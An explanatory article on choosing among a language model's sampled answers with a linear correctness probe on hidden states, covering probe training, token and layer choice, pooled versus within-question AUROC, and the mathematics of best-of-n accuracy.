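# Choosing among a language model's sampled answers with a correctness probe

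## What does it mean to rerank answers with a probe?

Reranking with a probe means choosing one answer from several that a language model has produced for the same question. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice, so asking it the same question thirty times can produce several different answers, some right and some wrong. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes internally while writing an answer to estimate how likely that answer is to be correct. Reranking returns the answer with the highest estimate.

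Those internal numbers sometimes carry information about correctness that the finished text doesn't show, and the gain from reranking can be large on questions the model usually gets wrong. But reranking can only find a right answer if the sample contains one, and a probe that separates easy questions from hard ones very well may still be bad at choosing between two answers to the same question.

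### Thirty answers to one question

At every step the model computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each token $i$ in its vocabulary. The sampler turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favours the front-runner:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and at $T=1$ one has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the odds are 9 to 1. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, and the less likely token's chance drops to about 1.2%. Raising $T$ to 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, and that token's chance rises to 25%. As $T$ approaches zero, the likelier token's chance approaches 100%. One unlikely token near the start can change the whole answer, because the model computes each later token from all the text before it.

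The *n* answers that someone samples for one question are its candidates. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 candidates at temperature 1 for each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. One question was which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The correct answer is Blaenavon. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download, produced Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. What the user finally sees depends on the selection rule:

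- Greedy decoding skips the sampling and takes the most probable token at every step. It gives a single answer, here very probably Caerleon.
- Random choice returns any candidate with equal probability, so it gives Blaenavon one time in thirty. Its expected accuracy is just the share of correct candidates, which makes it a useful baseline.
- Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer: Caerleon. Drawing more samples would only make that majority safer.
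- Best-of-n selection returns the candidate with the highest score from a verifier, which is the general word for anything that scores candidates. With the probe as verifier, the result was Blaenavon.

This example is one of five that Orgad and colleagues printed because the probe had chosen correctly on them. Over all the TriviaQA questions of this type, where the model mostly repeats one wrong answer but produces the right one at least once, the same probe chose correctly 53% of the time.

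### What the probe reads

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. This vector is called a hidden state, written $h_{l,t}$ for layer $l$ and token $t$. The model computes the logits from the last layer's hidden state. Readers see only the answer's text, not the hidden states.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

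$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h_{l,t} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The probe's $w$ and $b$ must be fitted beforehand on answers already marked right or wrong, and the language model stays frozen throughout. Applying the formula doesn't involve looking up any facts about Wales. The probe can help only if the hidden states of right and wrong answers differ along some consistent direction.

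The choice of token also matters because long responses contain many tokens. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the token that carries the answer is "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues call this the exact answer token, and they select among answers using the hidden state at the last such token. For the Welsh question, this gives one hidden state and one score for each of the thirty answers. The 29 Caerleon answers can score differently because the wording before the town's name can vary, so a common wrong answer has many chances to get a high score by luck. To be selected, the single Blaenavon answer had to score higher than all 29.

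### Where the idea comes from

Sampling many answers and scoring them predates the correctness probe. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model and marked each solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a verifier, a second language model with a small added output for the score, to predict the mark. In most experiments, they sampled 100 solutions to each test problem at temperature 0.7 and returned the one that the verifier scored highest. When trained on the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

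Later papers have other names for the same parts. In *V-STaR* (2024) the verifier is an "outcome-supervised reward model" and the procedure is "Best-of-k".

A reward model of this sort reads the finished solution as text. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, object that this takes too much computation, because a second model has to process every candidate that the generator has already processed. A probe reuses the vectors the generator has already computed, and scoring one candidate takes a few thousand multiplications. However, the user needs access to the hidden states, which the providers of closed models don't normally give out. A probe fitted to one model's vectors also can't be used on another's, whereas a text verifier can score answers from any source.

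A small probe may be able to judge a solution written by a model with billions of parameters. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues to separate good solutions from bad. If so, reading some of those cues may take little compute.

A year later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had the generator judge its own answers instead of using a second model. They sampled an answer, showed it to the model as a "proposed answer", and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. The score, which they call P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". With their 52-billion-parameter model, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. The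 scores depended heavily on the prompt format, and without worked examples they tended to be near 50%. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them clearly helped on short answers, but helped less on code and mathematics.

P(True) needs no labelled answers, which is its big advantage over a probe. Its weakness is that the model must give its judgement as a token in reply to a particular prompt, a step that a probe avoids.

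The same paper has a second score, P(IK), for "I know". It is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. P(IK) can help decide whether to answer, but it can't be used to select among candidate answers because it is the same for all of them.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed true and false statements to a model and trained a classifier on the resulting hidden states. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell tried it on five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. To check that it had learned more than the subject matter, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a held-out topic.

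Simpler linear classifiers soon followed. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), a linear classifier trained only on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not", while one trained on both kinds could generalize to new topics. These classifiers judged separate statements, not competing answers to one question. Orgad and colleagues combined the two lines of work by using a linear probe to choose among sampled answers.

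### How to measure a selector

Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. If 80 of 100 questions have at least one correct answer among their ten candidates, coverage is 80%, and no selector can score higher. Coverage is also called pass@n or oracle accuracy, and Cobbe and colleagues call it test@N.

Now suppose that on 50 of those 80 questions all ten candidates are correct. Any selector gets these right. The other 30 are mixed, meaning they have both correct and incorrect candidates, as the Welsh question just barely does. Selection can change the outcome only on mixed questions. If four in ten of the candidates on these 30 questions are correct, random choice reaches 62% overall, so a selector can gain up to 18 points or lose up to 12. When Li and Zhu train their scorer to rank candidates, they leave out questions that aren't mixed, because those questions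 have no pair of correct and incorrect candidates to rank.

Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a probe gives 200 answers a score of 0.7, about 140 of them should be correct; if only 100 are, the probe is overconfident.

Selecting an answer doesn't require calibrated scores, because only their order matters. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the same candidate on top. Good calibration isn't enough for selection either. If 60% of the answers are correct, a scorer that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated overall but can't choose between them.

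To select well, a probe must score correct answers above incorrect ones. The standard measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Pooled AUROC compares answers from all questions together, while within-question AUROC compares only answers to the same question.

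The two can differ wildly. Here are twenty made-up scores:

| | Correct candidates | Incorrect candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | nine, each scored 0.8 | one, scored 0.9 |
| Hard question | one, scored 0.2 | nine, each scored 0.3 |

Pooled AUROC is a respectable 0.81, because the correct answer has the higher score in 81 of the 100 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. All 81 pair a correct answer to the easy question with an incorrect answer to the hard one. Within each question, every correct answer scores below every incorrect one, so within-question AUROC is 0 and best-of-n returns a wrong answer both times. Random choice would get one of the two questions right on average.

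Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same question, and the "between" term covers pairs from different questions. In the made-up case, $\lambda$ is 0.18. A score that depends only on the question, such as P(IK), has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

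In real data $\lambda$ is usually tiny. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that on average 99.05% of correct–incorrect pairs came from different questions. One of the scores in that paper, the logit gap, which measures the model's certainty token by token, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799. On pairs from the same question it managed 0.583. (That figure gives more weight to questions with more pairs. Li and Zhu instead compute the AUROC for each question and then average, so published within-question figures aren't always comparable.)

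Many published figures for probes come from tests with only one answer per question, where $\lambda$ is zero. Orgad and colleagues, for example, test how well a probe at the exact answer token detects errors in Mistral-7B-Instruct's greedy answers to TriviaQA. They report an AUROC of 0.85 for the probe, 0.66 for P(True), and 0.74 for a version of P(True) that also uses the exact answer. This is good evidence that a probe flags doubtful answers better than the model's own estimate of their correctness does. It can't show that the probe would pick the right candidate out of thirty, so they needed the separate sampling experiment.

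Probes can show the same kind of drop. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a linear probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.650 on a Qwen model and 0.637 on a Ministral model. Its overall AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 higher, depending on the dataset. A within-question AUROC of 0.65 means that the probe scores a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question about two times in three.

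## How is a correctness probe trained and applied?

The choice of marked answers for fitting a probe, and of the hidden states that go with them, can decide whether the probe learns to rank candidates or only to spot questions the model finds easy. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Take questions with known reference answers and have the language model answer each of them, once or many times.
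2. Compare every answer with the reference and label it 1 (right) or 0 (wrong).
3. Save the model's hidden state at one or more tokens of each answer.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
5. Repeat the fit for other layers and tokens, and keep the combination that does best on validation questions, which played no part in the fit.
6. For a new question, sample *n* candidates and score each one from its hidden state at the chosen layer and token.
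7. Return the candidate with the highest score.

### Labelling the answers

Comparing an answer with a reference can be hard because a model may write "NYC" where the reference has "New York City". Orgad and colleagues count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate on all but one dataset, where it missed too many right answers. For that dataset, they had a language model do the comparison.

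In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how many correct answers are missed by a stricter rule that requires an exact match with the reference. They asked models for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. The rule recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. They therefore had a 14-billion-parameter model grade the remaining answers using a fixed checklist. They estimated from 1,080 hand-marked answers that this model found practically all the correct ones, and that 91% to 100% of the answers labelled correct were correct.

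Math solutions are easier to label. Li and Zhu labelled about 255,000 of them in two stages. They first used rules to extract each final answer and compare it with the reference answer, then had a language model check the solutions the rules hadn't accepted. The second stage changed 3.1% of the labels, nearly all from "wrong" to "right".

These errors mostly run in one direction, so they don't average out. If right answers with unusual wording count as wrong, the probe may learn to give lower scores to unusual wording.

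The training, validation and test data have to be split by question. If answers to the same question appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could do well on the test by memorizing the training answers.

### Fitting the classifier

The usual way to fit the linear probe is logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

As before, $h$ is the saved hidden state, $w$ holds the learned weights, and $b$ is a constant. The raw score $r = w \cdot h + b$ can be any number, and $\sigma$ turns it into $p$, the estimated probability that the answer is right.

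Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise a loss over the training answers, where $y_i$ is the label of answer $i$:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A right answer adds about 0.11 to the loss when $p=0.9$ and 2.30 when $p=0.1$. Each training answer changes the weights $w$ in proportion to $(y_i - p_i)\,h_i$. Right answers therefore move $w$ towards their hidden states and wrong answers move it away, with larger changes when $p_i$ is further from the label $y_i$.

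The last term, an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so the probe has thousands of weights to adjust. With only a few thousand training answers, it can fit nearly all of them without finding a pattern that holds for new questions.

Orgad and colleagues used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, and other settings made no significant difference. They had 10,000 training questions for most datasets, but a probe may need far fewer. Gekhman and colleagues found that 1,000 questions did almost as well as 2,000. Li and Zhu raised the within-question AUROC from 0.61 to 0.72 by going from 25 to 500 training problems on GSM8K, with 64 sampled solutions to each. However, their scorer is a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It has about two million parameters and reads the hidden states at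 the ends of the reasoning steps.

### Which token should the probe read?

Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. To see how much position matters, they trained probes at several tokens of the models' greedy answers. The table gives the probes' AUROC on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences where the model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and mathematics problems (Math).

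| Token | Mistral-7B-Instruct: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last of the response | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

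The probe does best at the exact answer token in every column, but the margin varies widely. On trivia, its AUROC there is 0.14 higher than at the last token of the response for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only 0.02 higher for Llama and 0.01 higher for the plain Mistral-7B, which lacks the extra training to follow instructions. For the plain Mistral-7B, the lowest probability that the model gave to any exact answer token reached an AUROC of 0.85, slightly above the probe's 0.84, and this score requires no training.

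The top row shows why AUROC alone isn't enough to choose which token to probe. A probe at the end of the question, like P(IK), has an AUROC of 0.76 on Mistral-7B-Instruct's trivia answers, higher than a probe at the last token of the response. But it gives all thirty candidates the same score, so it can't be used to choose among them. A probe used for selection has to read a token that comes after the candidates begin to differ.

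Orgad and colleagues use simple rules to find the exact answer token when only a few answers are possible. For trivia, they search the response for the reference answer. If it isn't there, they ask Mistral-7B-Instruct up to five times to copy out the short answer, and accept a copy only if the same text occurs in the response. They drop questions where this fails, because a failed extraction could otherwise indicate that the answer was wrong. When four models each extracted the answers from their own responses to 1,000 trivia questions, they succeeded 95% to 99% of the time.

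Locating the answer within each candidate is less convenient in real use, because a new question has no reference answer to search for. A language model would have to extract the answer from every candidate, and thirty extra calls to a language model take far more compute than applying a linear probe thirty times. The training data may also have a small problem, because string search locates the right answers while a language model locates the wrong ones. If the language model tends to copy out slightly longer or shorter phrases, the probe could learn to use that difference.

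The simplest way to avoid the problem is to ask for just the answer. Gekhman and colleagues told their models to reply with only the name of the person or company, so the answer needed almost no extraction.

When a model reasons at length before answering, a probe can also read the hidden state at the last token between the reasoning and the answer, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* does. Candidates already differ at that point because their reasoning differs, so the probe can at least rank them. But Orgad and colleagues got worse results just before the exact answer than at its last token, so reading the hidden state too early may partly explain the weak within-question AUROC of about 0.65.

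### Which layer?

Most papers find that the best layers to probe are somewhere between the middle and the top of the model. Orgad and colleagues report that middle to later layers work best. Gekhman and colleagues found that ranking improved up to about layer 11 or 12 of 32, then mostly levelled off, with a tiny drop in the last few layers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports that the best layers were roughly 60% to 65% of the way up, and that results on datasets the probe wasn't trained on got worse in layers nearer the output.

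Li and Zhu use the final layer. In their tests on GSM8K, nearby layers sometimes matched or beat it, but the final layer was always competitive, and using it meant they didn't have to search for the best layer for each model and dataset. They suggest that the final layer is most directly shaped for predicting the next token, so the layers just below it may keep more information about the reasoning. Joining the top four layers raised accuracy with their smallest model from 86.3% to 86.9%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

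A probe could also read any of several vectors in each layer. One is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer. Another is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Orgad and colleagues found no significant difference between them. So beyond roughly the first third of the model, the exact layer seems to matter less than the token, at least on questions like those the probe trained on.

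Searching over 32 layers and four token positions, for example, means comparing 128 probes, and the one with the best score will look somewhat better than it is on the questions used to select it. Researchers should therefore select the probe on validation questions and measure its final performance on questions used for neither training nor selection.

Saving hidden states takes fairly little storage if the token is chosen in advance. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, saving every layer at one token takes about 260 kilobytes per answer at 16 bits per number, or 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 answers. Saving every token of 200-token answers would take 200 times as much.

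### Which wrong answers should the probe learn from?

Orgad and colleagues trained their probe on one greedy answer per question. Gekhman and colleagues argue that training data of this sort may teach a probe the wrong lesson. They sort answers into four cells:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | A: known and correct | C: unknown and correct (a lucky guess) |
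| The answer is wrong | B: known and wrong (a slip) | D: unknown and wrong |

A language model usually answers correctly if it has learned the answer and incorrectly if it hasn't. A probe can therefore separate most right answers from wrong ones just by detecting whether the model has learned the answer. Such a probe would be good at flagging doubtful answers but bad at choosing among sampled answers to the same question, because what the model has learned is the same for all of them.

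Some other researchers pair the reference answer with a made-up wrong one. The made-up answer is often one the model would hardly ever write, so the probe may learn which answers the model is likely to write instead of which are right.

Gekhman and colleagues' solution, knowledge-aware probing, trains only on cells A and B. They can't directly observe what a model knows, so they take a correct greedy answer as a sign of knowledge and use it as the positive example. For the negative example, they sample 200 more answers to the same question at temperature 2, where slips are common, and pick a wrong one at random. Their training set has 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Because every question appears once under each label, its difficulty can't predict the label.

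This is a sensible argument, but as they point out, they didn't test the choice against the alternatives, so we can't tell from their results how much it helps.

The restriction to known questions may not be the important part. Taking one right and one wrong answer from any question that has both among its samples would balance difficulty just as well. The restriction also rests on the assumption that hidden states carry little information about correctness when the model doesn't know the answer. And it means that the greedy answer is right on every training question, whereas selection can only improve on greedy decoding where the greedy answer is wrong.

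The probe may still partly learn to separate likely answers from unlikely ones, because a greedy answer is usually likely and a wrong answer sampled at temperature 2 often isn't. But it can't have learned only likelihood, since choosing answers with the probe worked better than choosing them by the model's own probabilities.

### Scoring single answers or comparing pairs

The logistic loss above treats every answer separately. It asks whether this answer is right, and never whether it is better than another answer to the same question. Li and Zhu train on the comparison directly. For one question, let $P$ be the set of correct candidates, $N$ the set of incorrect ones, and $r$ the raw scores. Their loss is

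$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\log\left(1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}\right)$$

Suppose a correct candidate has a raw score of 1 and two incorrect ones have scores of 0 and 2. The correct candidate is paired with each incorrect one. The pair with the lower-scoring incorrect candidate is in the right order and has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.31$, while the other pair is in the wrong order and has a loss of $\log(1+e^{1}) \approx 1.31$. The overall loss is their average, 0.81. If training raises the correct candidate's score to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the pair losses fall to 0.05 and 0.31, and the average falls to 0.18.

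Adding 5 to all three of the original scores leaves the pairwise loss at 0.81, because the differences between them don't change. The per-answer loss, averaged over the three candidates, rises from 1.04 to 4.00, even though best-of-*n* would return the same candidate. Training with a per-answer loss therefore also adjusts the overall level of the scores for each question, which has no effect on selection.

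For a linear probe this is easy to see in the algebra:

$$r_i - r_j = w\cdot(h_i - h_j)$$

The constant $b$ cancels, and so does anything the two candidates' hidden states have in common. If a question's difficulty adds the same vector to every candidate's hidden state, detecting that vector can't lower a pairwise loss.

The drawback of a pairwise probe is that its scores have no fixed zero point. They can be used to pick which of eight answers seems most likely to be right, but they don't give the probability that it is right, so there is no obvious threshold for refusing to answer.

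Li and Zhu compared three losses with the same network and the same candidates from Qwen3-1.7B. One loss, ListMLE, learns a complete ordering of the candidates, so it has to rank equally correct answers arbitrarily. MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. Accuracy is for the best of eight candidates.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K within-question AUROC | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 within-question AUROC |
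|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 85.9% | 0.718 | 66.9% | 0.620 |
| ListMLE | 84.6% | 0.694 | 66.7% | 0.614 |
| Per-answer | 83.9% | 0.687 | 66.6% | 0.587 |

On GSM8K the pairwise loss beats the per-answer loss by two points, and each figure has a standard deviation of about half a point. On MATH-500 the gap in accuracy is a third of a point, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 2.2, so it could easily be noise. I read this as a modest advantage for comparing pairs, though it comes from a small network and a linear probe might behave differently.

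In an unreviewed single-author deposit on Zenodo, a public repository, Yudin (2026) trains a linear probe on pairs of answers to the same question. At each of eight layers, Yudin takes the mean and standard deviation of the hidden states, along with the final token's hidden state, and compresses each of these 24 vectors to 256 numbers. The probe is linear in the resulting 6,144 numbers. Yudin finds that a per-answer classifier can have a higher AUROC than the pairwise probe but be worse at selecting answers. This makes sense if much of the classifier's AUROC came from telling easy questions from hard ones.

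Yudin's pairwise probe reached 56.4% accuracy on TriviaQA when choosing among four candidates per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 51.3% for majority vote. Each figure had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs. The probe picked a correct answer on 91.2% of the questions that had at least one, but this includes questions where all four candidates were correct and any choice was right. On mathematics problems with four candidates, the gain over majority vote was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. This result is weak evidence on its own, although it is consistent with the GSM8K comparison.

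### Has the probe learned the facts itself?

A probe might also perform well by learning facts from its training set. If several training questions have the same novelist as their correct answer, the probe could learn to give that name higher scores. Those scores would then reflect the probe's training rather than what the language model computes.

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by making sure that the people, books, products and companies in the training questions and answers didn't appear in the test. To check whether any useful facts still carried over, they trained six classifiers on the text alone, using either word frequencies or the average of the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. For each kind of input, they tried logistic regression and two larger neural networks. The test had one right and one wrong answer per question, so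 guessing would give 50% accuracy.

All six classifiers fitted at least 95.6% of their training answers but scored between 49.1% and 50.9% on the test. A linear probe on the hidden states of the same model, Qwen3-32B, scored 64.0%. Evidently, nothing in the wording of the training set helped with the test questions. Question difficulty couldn't have helped either, since each question appeared with both a right and a wrong answer. The probe's extra 14 points must come from something the model computes in its layers.

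Li and Zhu saw a similar gap on GSM8K. A text-only network about the same size as theirs had a within-question AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.69 for a version that read only the last hidden state of each solution.

Still, 64% is far from reliable. The probe that scored it had fitted 99.9% of its training answers, so a high training score is almost no evidence that a probe will work well on new answers.

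### Scoring new candidates

If the software that runs the language model doesn't save the hidden states during sampling, the model has to process each finished answer once more. Gekhman and colleagues do this by feeding in the question and answer together, formatted as though the model had just written the answer. This also lets them score answers that the model never produced. They also tried reading the hidden states from a prompt that asks the model to verify the answer, and the probe did about equally well.

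The new candidates should resemble the training answers, including in sampling temperature. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses a temperature of 0.6 for its tests and 1.5 for a later training stage. Because temperature shifts the hidden states, the paper repeats its probe selection on validation answers sampled at 1.5. The best choice stayed the same for the Qwen model but moved from layer 20 to layer 24 for the Ministral model. Orgad and colleagues trained their probe on greedy answers and used it to score candidates sampled at temperature 1. Despite this bigger mismatch, the probe improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried.

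## What decides whether the selected answer is right, and do more samples keep helping?

Extra samples always raise coverage, but they can make the selected answer less likely to be right, even when the scorer ranks most pairs of answers correctly. We can see when this happens by working out the accuracy for a single question.

### Two candidates

Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Let $K$ be the within-question AUROC, or how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Coverage after $n$ samples is

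$$C_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

because a sample lacks a correct answer only when the model goes wrong $n$ times in a row. At $p=0.3$, coverage is 51% with two samples, 76% with four and 94% with eight.

With two candidates, the selected answer is right if both are right, or if exactly one is right and it has the higher score:

$$S_2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)K$$

For $p=0.3$ and $K=0.8$ this gives $0.09 + 0.42 \times 0.8 = 0.426$. A random pick would be right 30% of the time, and a perfect scorer 51%. Subtracting $p$ gives the gain over a random pick:

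$$S_2 - p = p(1-p)(2K-1)$$

Going from one sample to two helps exactly when $K$ is above one half, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) note in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. The gain is largest when the model is right half the time, and even then a scorer with $K=0.65$ adds only 7.5 percentage points. If the model is right 2% of the time, a perfect scorer adds just under 2 percentage points.

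### Any number of candidates

With three or more candidates, $K$ no longer determines the accuracy, which depends on the full distribution of scores. Let $f_c(s)$ and $f_w(s)$ be the densities of the scores of correct and wrong answers to the question, and let $F_c(s)$ and $F_w(s)$ be the probabilities that a correct or a wrong answer scores below $s$.

Suppose one particular candidate is correct and has score $s$. It wins if the other $n-1$ candidates all score below $s$, and each of them does so with probability $pF_c(s)+(1-p)F_w(s)$. Any of the $n$ candidates could be the winner, so

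$$S_n = n\int p\,f_c(s)\,\big[\,pF_c(s)+(1-p)F_w(s)\,\big]^{n-1}\,ds$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a version for tied scores. The proof assumes that the candidates are independent draws, which holds when the model generates each answer from scratch.

Two made-up scorers show what $K$ doesn't measure. Both have $K=0.8$, and again $p=0.3$. The first overrates a fifth of the wrong answers, scoring them above every correct answer, and scores the rest below every correct answer. The second underrates a fifth of the correct answers, scoring them below every wrong answer, and scores the rest above every wrong answer.

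| Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy if the scorer underrates some correct answers | Accuracy if the scorer overrates some wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 66.6% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 88.9% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 8.9% |
| 32 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 0.8% |

The last column is $0.86^n - 0.56^n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Each sample has a 14% chance of being a wrong answer that the scorer overrates, and one such answer is enough to make the selected answer wrong. Accuracy peaks at 46% with three samples, then falls toward zero. If the scorer instead underrates correct answers, more sampling compensates, because the model eventually produces a correct answer that gets a high score.

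### Can AUROC predict the accuracy?

Gekhman and colleagues give a formula that needs only $p$ and $K$:

$$S_n \approx \sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}\Big\{1-\big[1-K^{\,n-i}\big]^i\Big\}$$

The part before the curly brackets is the probability that $i$ of the $n$ candidates are correct. $K^{n-i}$ is meant to be the probability that one correct answer outscores all $n-i$ wrong ones. The expression in curly brackets is meant to be the probability that at least one of the $i$ correct answers does so.

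The formula is exact for two candidates. For more than two, it is an approximation because it treats all comparisons as independent, although those that share a candidate aren't. For example, a scorer that assigns random scores has $K=0.5$. If one of three candidates is correct, the formula gives $0.5^2 = 1/4$, but the true probability of selecting it is $1/3$ because each candidate is equally likely to score highest. If two of the three are correct, the formula overestimates the probability of selecting a correct one, giving $3/4$ instead of $2/3$.

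An answer that has outscored one rival probably has a high score, which makes it likelier to outscore the next. Treating the comparisons as independent therefore underestimates how often the correct answer wins, by a large factor when there are many candidates. Suppose one answer in thirty is correct, as with Blaenavon, and that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread and $K=0.8$. The correct answer then wins about 23% of the time, but multiplying 29 comparisons as if they were independent gives $0.8^{29}$, or about 0.15%. As $n$ grows, the approximation tends to zero for every $K$ below 1 (if $p$ is also below 1), whereas the accuracy of random scoring stays at $p$.

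Gekhman and colleagues use the formula to argue that a higher $K$ improves the chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. Their example has five answers, two correct and three wrong. One model ranks them, from the top: correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, correct. Another ranks them: wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong.

There are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The first ranking has three of them in the right order and the second has four, so $K$ is 0.50 and 0.67. (The paper prints these values as 3/10 and 4/10, apparently dividing by all ten pairs that five answers can form.) But only the first ranking, which has the lower $K$, has a correct answer on top. Having that answer first instead of second gives it only one more correctly ordered pair.

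A perfect $K$ is enough to determine best-of-*n* accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-*n* at any *n*. For right-or-wrong answers, this means that accuracy equals coverage. When $K$ is less than perfect, accuracy also depends on where in the ranking the mistakes fall.

### The top of the score range

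The exact formula has a simpler reading. Define the local precision at score $s$ as the probability that an answer to this question with that score is correct:

$$\eta(s) = \frac{p\,f_c(s)}{p\,f_c(s)+(1-p)\,f_w(s)}$$

Best-of-*n* accuracy is the average of $\eta$ at the winner's score, as Iyengar shows while deriving a result about large *n*. Drawing more samples raises the winner's score, so accuracy can fall as *n* grows only if, over some range of scores, a higher score means a lower chance of being right.

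A probe calibrated on each question separately would never have this problem, because its local precision would equal its score. A probe calibrated only over all questions together could still have it, because it could be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

Suppose the probe's raw scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 for correct answers, mean 0 for wrong ones, and standard deviation 1 for both. $K$ is then 0.76. With $p=0.3$, an answer is correct 66% of the time if it scores 2, 84% if it scores 3, and 93% if it scores 4. More samples always help here, but only gradually, because the highest score rises slowly with the number of candidates. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.5, compared with 2.5 for a hundred draws and 3.2 for a thousand. Best-of-*n* accuracy is about 65% with ten candidates, where coverage is 97%, and about 84% with a hundred,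 where coverage is practically 100%.

Yano and colleagues analyse this gap using extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The failure rate shrinks exponentially in *n* with a perfect selector, but they find that it shrinks only at a roughly polynomial rate when the selector is imperfect and scores are normally distributed, even when accuracy eventually reaches 100%.

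If the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and everything else stays the same, $K$ falls only to 0.71. But local precision now peaks at 49% for a score of 1.8 and drops to 39% at 3, 20% at 4 and 5% at 5, so a very high score becomes evidence that the answer is wrong. Accuracy still rises from one sample to two, but it falls towards zero as *n* becomes large.

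For normal scores with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, Yano and colleagues estimate when the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one:

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

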